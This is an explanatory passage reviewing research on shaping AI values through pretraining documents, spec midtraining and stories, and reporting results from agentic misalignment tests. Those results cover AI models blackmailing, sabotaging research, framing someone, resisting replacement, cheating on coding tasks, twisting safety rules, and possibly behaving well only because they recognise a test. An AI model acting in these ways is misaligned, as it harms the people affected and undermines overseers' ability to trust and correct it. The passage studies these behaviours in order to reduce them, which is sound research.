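In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI shapes these expectations. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They removed most of this text for one model. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a dilemma and takes either the good option or the bad one. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the other option. Each test question describes a situation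 and offers two actions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the bad action.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the first and third models had little preference either way. The last row is much better evidence, especially since the effect carried over to questions that had no matching documents. The effect also persisted after all four models received the same fine-tuning. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model in the last row picked the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up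 better than the ordinary one.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging test with some of the same documents. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on the good examples and another on the bad ones, then gave both reinforcement learning on maths, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In tests of agents, such as whether they cheat on impossible coding tasks, the two copies did not differ significantly on average from each other or from a third copy trained on neither set.

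In the chat tests, both copies did at least as well as the third. Training on stories about misalignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the story behaved. That could also explain the odd result from Tice and colleagues. So the text a model is trained on affects its default behavior, but stories about good AIs don't reliably produce a good agent.

### The same examples, two different values

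In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to teach a model the reasons for the conduct expected of it. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on examples of good conduct. In this stage, the model learns to predict machine-written documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's document about how the model should behave.

Li and colleagues first tried this with chats in which the assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, favour American culture, or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

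The two copies ended up with different values on subjects that did not appear in the cheese chats. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Bayes' rule roughly describes what happened. Choices that fit two values equally well don't change the odds between them, as with the click in the spreadsheet. If the documents have already moved the odds to 95:5, the cheese chats leave them there. Copies that read the documents but weren't trained on the cheese chats showed the value less strongly, so the chats also had an effect. Perhaps they taught the model that the value in the documents applied to its own choices.

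The experiment supports the first side of the dispute. The examples were consistent with more than one value, and the other documents the model was given determined which one it learned. But those documents nearly stated the answer, so a stricter test is whether the model also behaves better when it has an incentive to misbehave.

### Replacing an AI that would rather stay

For the agentic misalignment test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, with no tools.

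They compared this with a version of deliberative alignment, the method that OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI puts the relevant safety rules into the prompt, has a model reason about them and answer, then deletes the rules from the prompt. Fine-tuning on the resulting examples teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them when they are not in the prompt. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules. Li and colleagues copied only the fine-tuning stage, so OpenAI's full method might do better than their baseline.

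| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of harmful behaviour across the tests. Neither the documents nor the examples did nearly as well alone. Training on the documents and then on examples without written reasoning worked better than training only on examples with it. This result may be useful to developers who avoid training a model's chain of thought directly to keep it informative.

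The example conversations were nothing like the test, but the spec discussed the same temptation that the test presents. The results show that a model taught an attitude to being replaced, along with the reasons for it, can keep that attitude in an unfamiliar setting, but they don't show that it would resist a temptation the spec never discussed.

The advantage also depends on how many examples the model gets. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, training with the documents needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same misalignment rate. On Qwen3, it needed a sixtieth as many when the examples had no written reasoning and a tenth as many when they did. The documents are extra training data, so the total saving is smaller. But with 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as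 well without the documents. Both misalignment rates were then close to zero, so the test was too easy to show a difference.

### Explained rules against more rules

Developers differ over whether to give a model detailed rules or to explain the values behind a few rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained each one. The third instead split each rule into many narrower ones, at about the same length as the explanations. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

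The explanations and the extra rules both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. They differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

It makes sense that explanations would help most here, because a rule is harder to twist when its purpose is written next to it. The comparison is still only moderate evidence for teaching reasons, because extra rules also produced much of the overall improvement. Some of the benefit of explaining a rule may therefore come from saying more about it.

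### Advice that worked better than practice

Kutasov and colleagues more directly compared examples of good conduct with and without reasons. They first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the test. For these, they had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't act unethically.

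They then had the model answer such scenarios with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to object openly to unjust rules. They deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved well with and without the instructions, but explained itself differently. In one transcript without them, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It mostly discusses vessel safety and delays, then refuses. In a transcript with the instructions, an AI that could falsify performance data discusses its obligation to be honest, then plans to challenge the unfair measure through proper channels.

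The next table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour in three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more reasoning about values | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
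| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on 10,000 examples of resisting almost the same temptation as in the test helped surprisingly little. It is more surprising that training on conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI only helps them think it through worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios close to the test. In one conversation, a user who protects a regional power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, goes through the risks on each side and suggests ways to speed up the approval process instead.

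The advice also did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. This matters because training a model on scenarios like the test can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

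To produce the advice, Anthropic had Claude write and revise a dilemma, draft an answer with instructions to follow the constitution (Anthropic's name for its model spec), and then rewrite the answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided. Leaving out the revision of the dilemma raised harmful behaviour only to 2%, within the margin of error, but leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%. Training on the unrevised answers was hardly better than no extra training, so advice about ethics was not enough by itself.

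### Documents, stories and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories narrate how a character reaches a decision, so they can include deliberation that a record of actions omits. Many show what the researchers call good mental health, such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The stories aren't about blackmail.

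A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the mental-health stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories have to be about mental health, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The suggested explanation, which resembles Schulman's account of hallucination, is that models usually learn new facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states a fact the model hasn't learned may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

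They then checked whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning, using several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on the constitution documents started ahead on the tests of values and conduct and stayed ahead. But this reinforcement learning was itself about avoiding harm. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect of the stories had largely faded after training on maths and coding, which seems a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 on, and report that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment tests, but those models also had many other improvements to their training.

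### Is it the reasons that help?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems best. Their results fit this, but the better examples differed from the ordinary ones in other ways. The most effective instruction was for the model to be honest, open and willing to leave final decisions to people, so the answers probably showed more of these qualities as well as more reasoning. The final rewrite of the advice could also change what Claude recommended, not only its explanation.

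In the maze experiments, small models learned well from traces that belonged to other mazes. A useful control could therefore keep each refusal but attach the reasoning from an unrelated dilemma. If harmful behaviour still fell to 3%, the content of the reasons would not explain the drop.

More varied training can help even when it adds no new reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved noticeably faster on the agentic tests. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also led to broad improvements, including on subjects not used in training. Explaining good conduct first may therefore be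 one good method among several.

Training a model on written reasoning doesn't always replace its old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) taught small open models to reason about safety by training them on traces from other models. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, it often still reasoned in the new style, but its internal activity on unsafe answers was closer to the original model's. For many of the prompts where it failed, more than half of its eight attempts were safe.

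They used this to pick, from the eight attempts, the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. On average, this cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35%, depending on the test. It also lowered scores by about 8% on school maths and about 11% on general knowledge. The similarity is what we would expect if models fall back on earlier training when they don't learn the new lesson, but it doesn't prove that the old behaviour caused the failures.

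### A test at another company

Li and colleagues worked with Anthropic, so the two most favourable studies come largely from one developer. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is a useful check from another developer. It adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash, using a list of traits in place of a constitution, and tested the model on four tasks unlike its training data. These included the agentic misalignment test and a role-play in which a therapist should not endorse a client's delusions.

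Training on chats improved results on all four tasks, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Training on documents helped on most of them, and often added to the effect of the chats. But for many weeks the team got no benefit from documents, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities. They had more success when they started from a model that hadn't yet learned to chat, and when they planned how each document would show a trait and why. They also suspect that a spec works better if it explains how to weigh the traits against each other, though they didn't test this separately.

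A set of good examples can still teach the wrong lesson. Researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote many conversations in which it did. Each looked sensible, but the model started asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?", because the examples contained no clear requests to show when it shouldn't ask. Similarly, a driving model trained to imitate people can learn the wrong cause for braking.

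The DeepMind study confirms that the overall approach can work outside Anthropic. It didn't compare explained traits with unexplained ones, so it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

### Reciting a value and acting on it

A model could learn to describe a value perfectly and still ignore it. The DeepMind researchers saw something like this in their early attempts, when document training made Gemini better at listing the traits before it reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the experimental models that knew the constitution better also tended to do better on open questions about values and to blackmail less. They take this to mean that the models had absorbed some of the content as well as memorising it.

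They also found that models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the difference remained even in Opus 4.5. A model may therefore be able to describe what its character is supposed to believe without fully identifying with that character.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) tries to close the gap between a model's stated principles and its responses, using reinforcement learning that evaluates the two together. The improvement in consistency carried over to new requests. Consistency doesn't guarantee good values, though, since a model can state a bad principle and follow it.

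The reasons in all this training are statements, and they need not match the computation that leads to an action. In Kutasov and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets, the "reasoning" is the explanation that the user sees. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, was switched off. In the agentic test, the trained model listed its options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles before it acted. Its conduct improved along with its explanations, which is encouraging, but this alone doesn't establish whether the explanation led to the choice.

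A model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. OpenAI raises this possibility for document training, since a model trained on many documents about misaligned AIs may be better at detecting tests for misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining predated the publication of the agentic misalignment scenarios, so the models can't have seen the scenarios in pretraining, but they could still have identified the situation as a possible test.

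Some critics worry most about models much more capable than today's. The forum post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that a well-behaved character may include rebellious impulses that it holds back, and that these could resurface once a model believes it no longer has to care what people think. Another post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that a perceptive model will recognise the documents as fabricated and could come to distrust the people who wrote them. A reply to that post recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and cites a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well such training worked. That is a good answer for present models, but neither side has evidence about far more capable ones. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods may not keep working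 as models improve.

### Whose reasons are they?

A model wrote the reasons in these experiments to fit a developer's document. They don't record a person's actual thinking, so they resemble the rationalisations that *Recon* distinguished from real reasoning. This matters less for teaching than for predicting a particular person, because a good argument against blackmail is still good if a model wrote it. But it does change what the trained model learns. The cheese experiment transferred a value that the researchers had chosen, and the constitution documents transfer Anthropic's account of good conduct as Claude interprets it.

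The method therefore depends on a teacher that already has reasonably good judgement. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 to write the advice because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. They also tried selecting training examples with Anthropic's reward model at the time. That worked worse than checking that the AI had behaved well, probably because the reward model was a poor judge of these situations.

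The teacher also has to interpret a document with gaps. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poorer areas less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve leading models disagreed strongly on over 70,000 of them.

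Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published spec. On requests where models disagreed most, all five broke the spec together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. The spec sometimes gave conflicting instructions, such as to assume good intentions but withhold information that could be dangerous. Three models judged whether answers complied, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that writes explanations for such a spec has to settle these conflicts, and its choices will enter the training data even though no one decided on them.

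### Side effects on other values

Teaching one value can also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four open models to follow one value each, then tested how this affected all 66, using situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a model follows some other value in a share $a$ of the relevant situations before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

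$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose training a model to be empathetic raises the share of situations in which it is patient from 60% to 80%. The effect is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. If the same training lowers the share in which it is frank from 60% to 45%, the effect is −0.15 ÷ 0.6 = −0.25, or a quarter of the possible decline. The example is invented, but Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter.

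They wanted to predict these effects before training. The similarity of two values' written definitions was almost useless for this, with a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effect. Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45, still well below the best possible score of about 0.89. Values with similar definitions may have little effect on each other in training, which is a problem for anyone who designs a spec by reading it.

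Internal activity also helped to predict which combinations of values models would return to after a reply that went against them. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted such a reply into their conversations. Models were more likely to return to their values when the six had more similar patterns of internal activity (a correlation of 0.43). The similarity of the values' written definitions was not significantly related to whether models returned to them.

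These experiments trained models on conduct and preferences, so they don't show whether explaining a value would limit its side effects, but they do suggest that developers should check the data as well as the spec. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed an open model through post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning, then weaker in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Before any training on those pairs, the researchers could predict the changes it would cause with a correlation of 0.741, using only the pairs and the model's internal activity on them.
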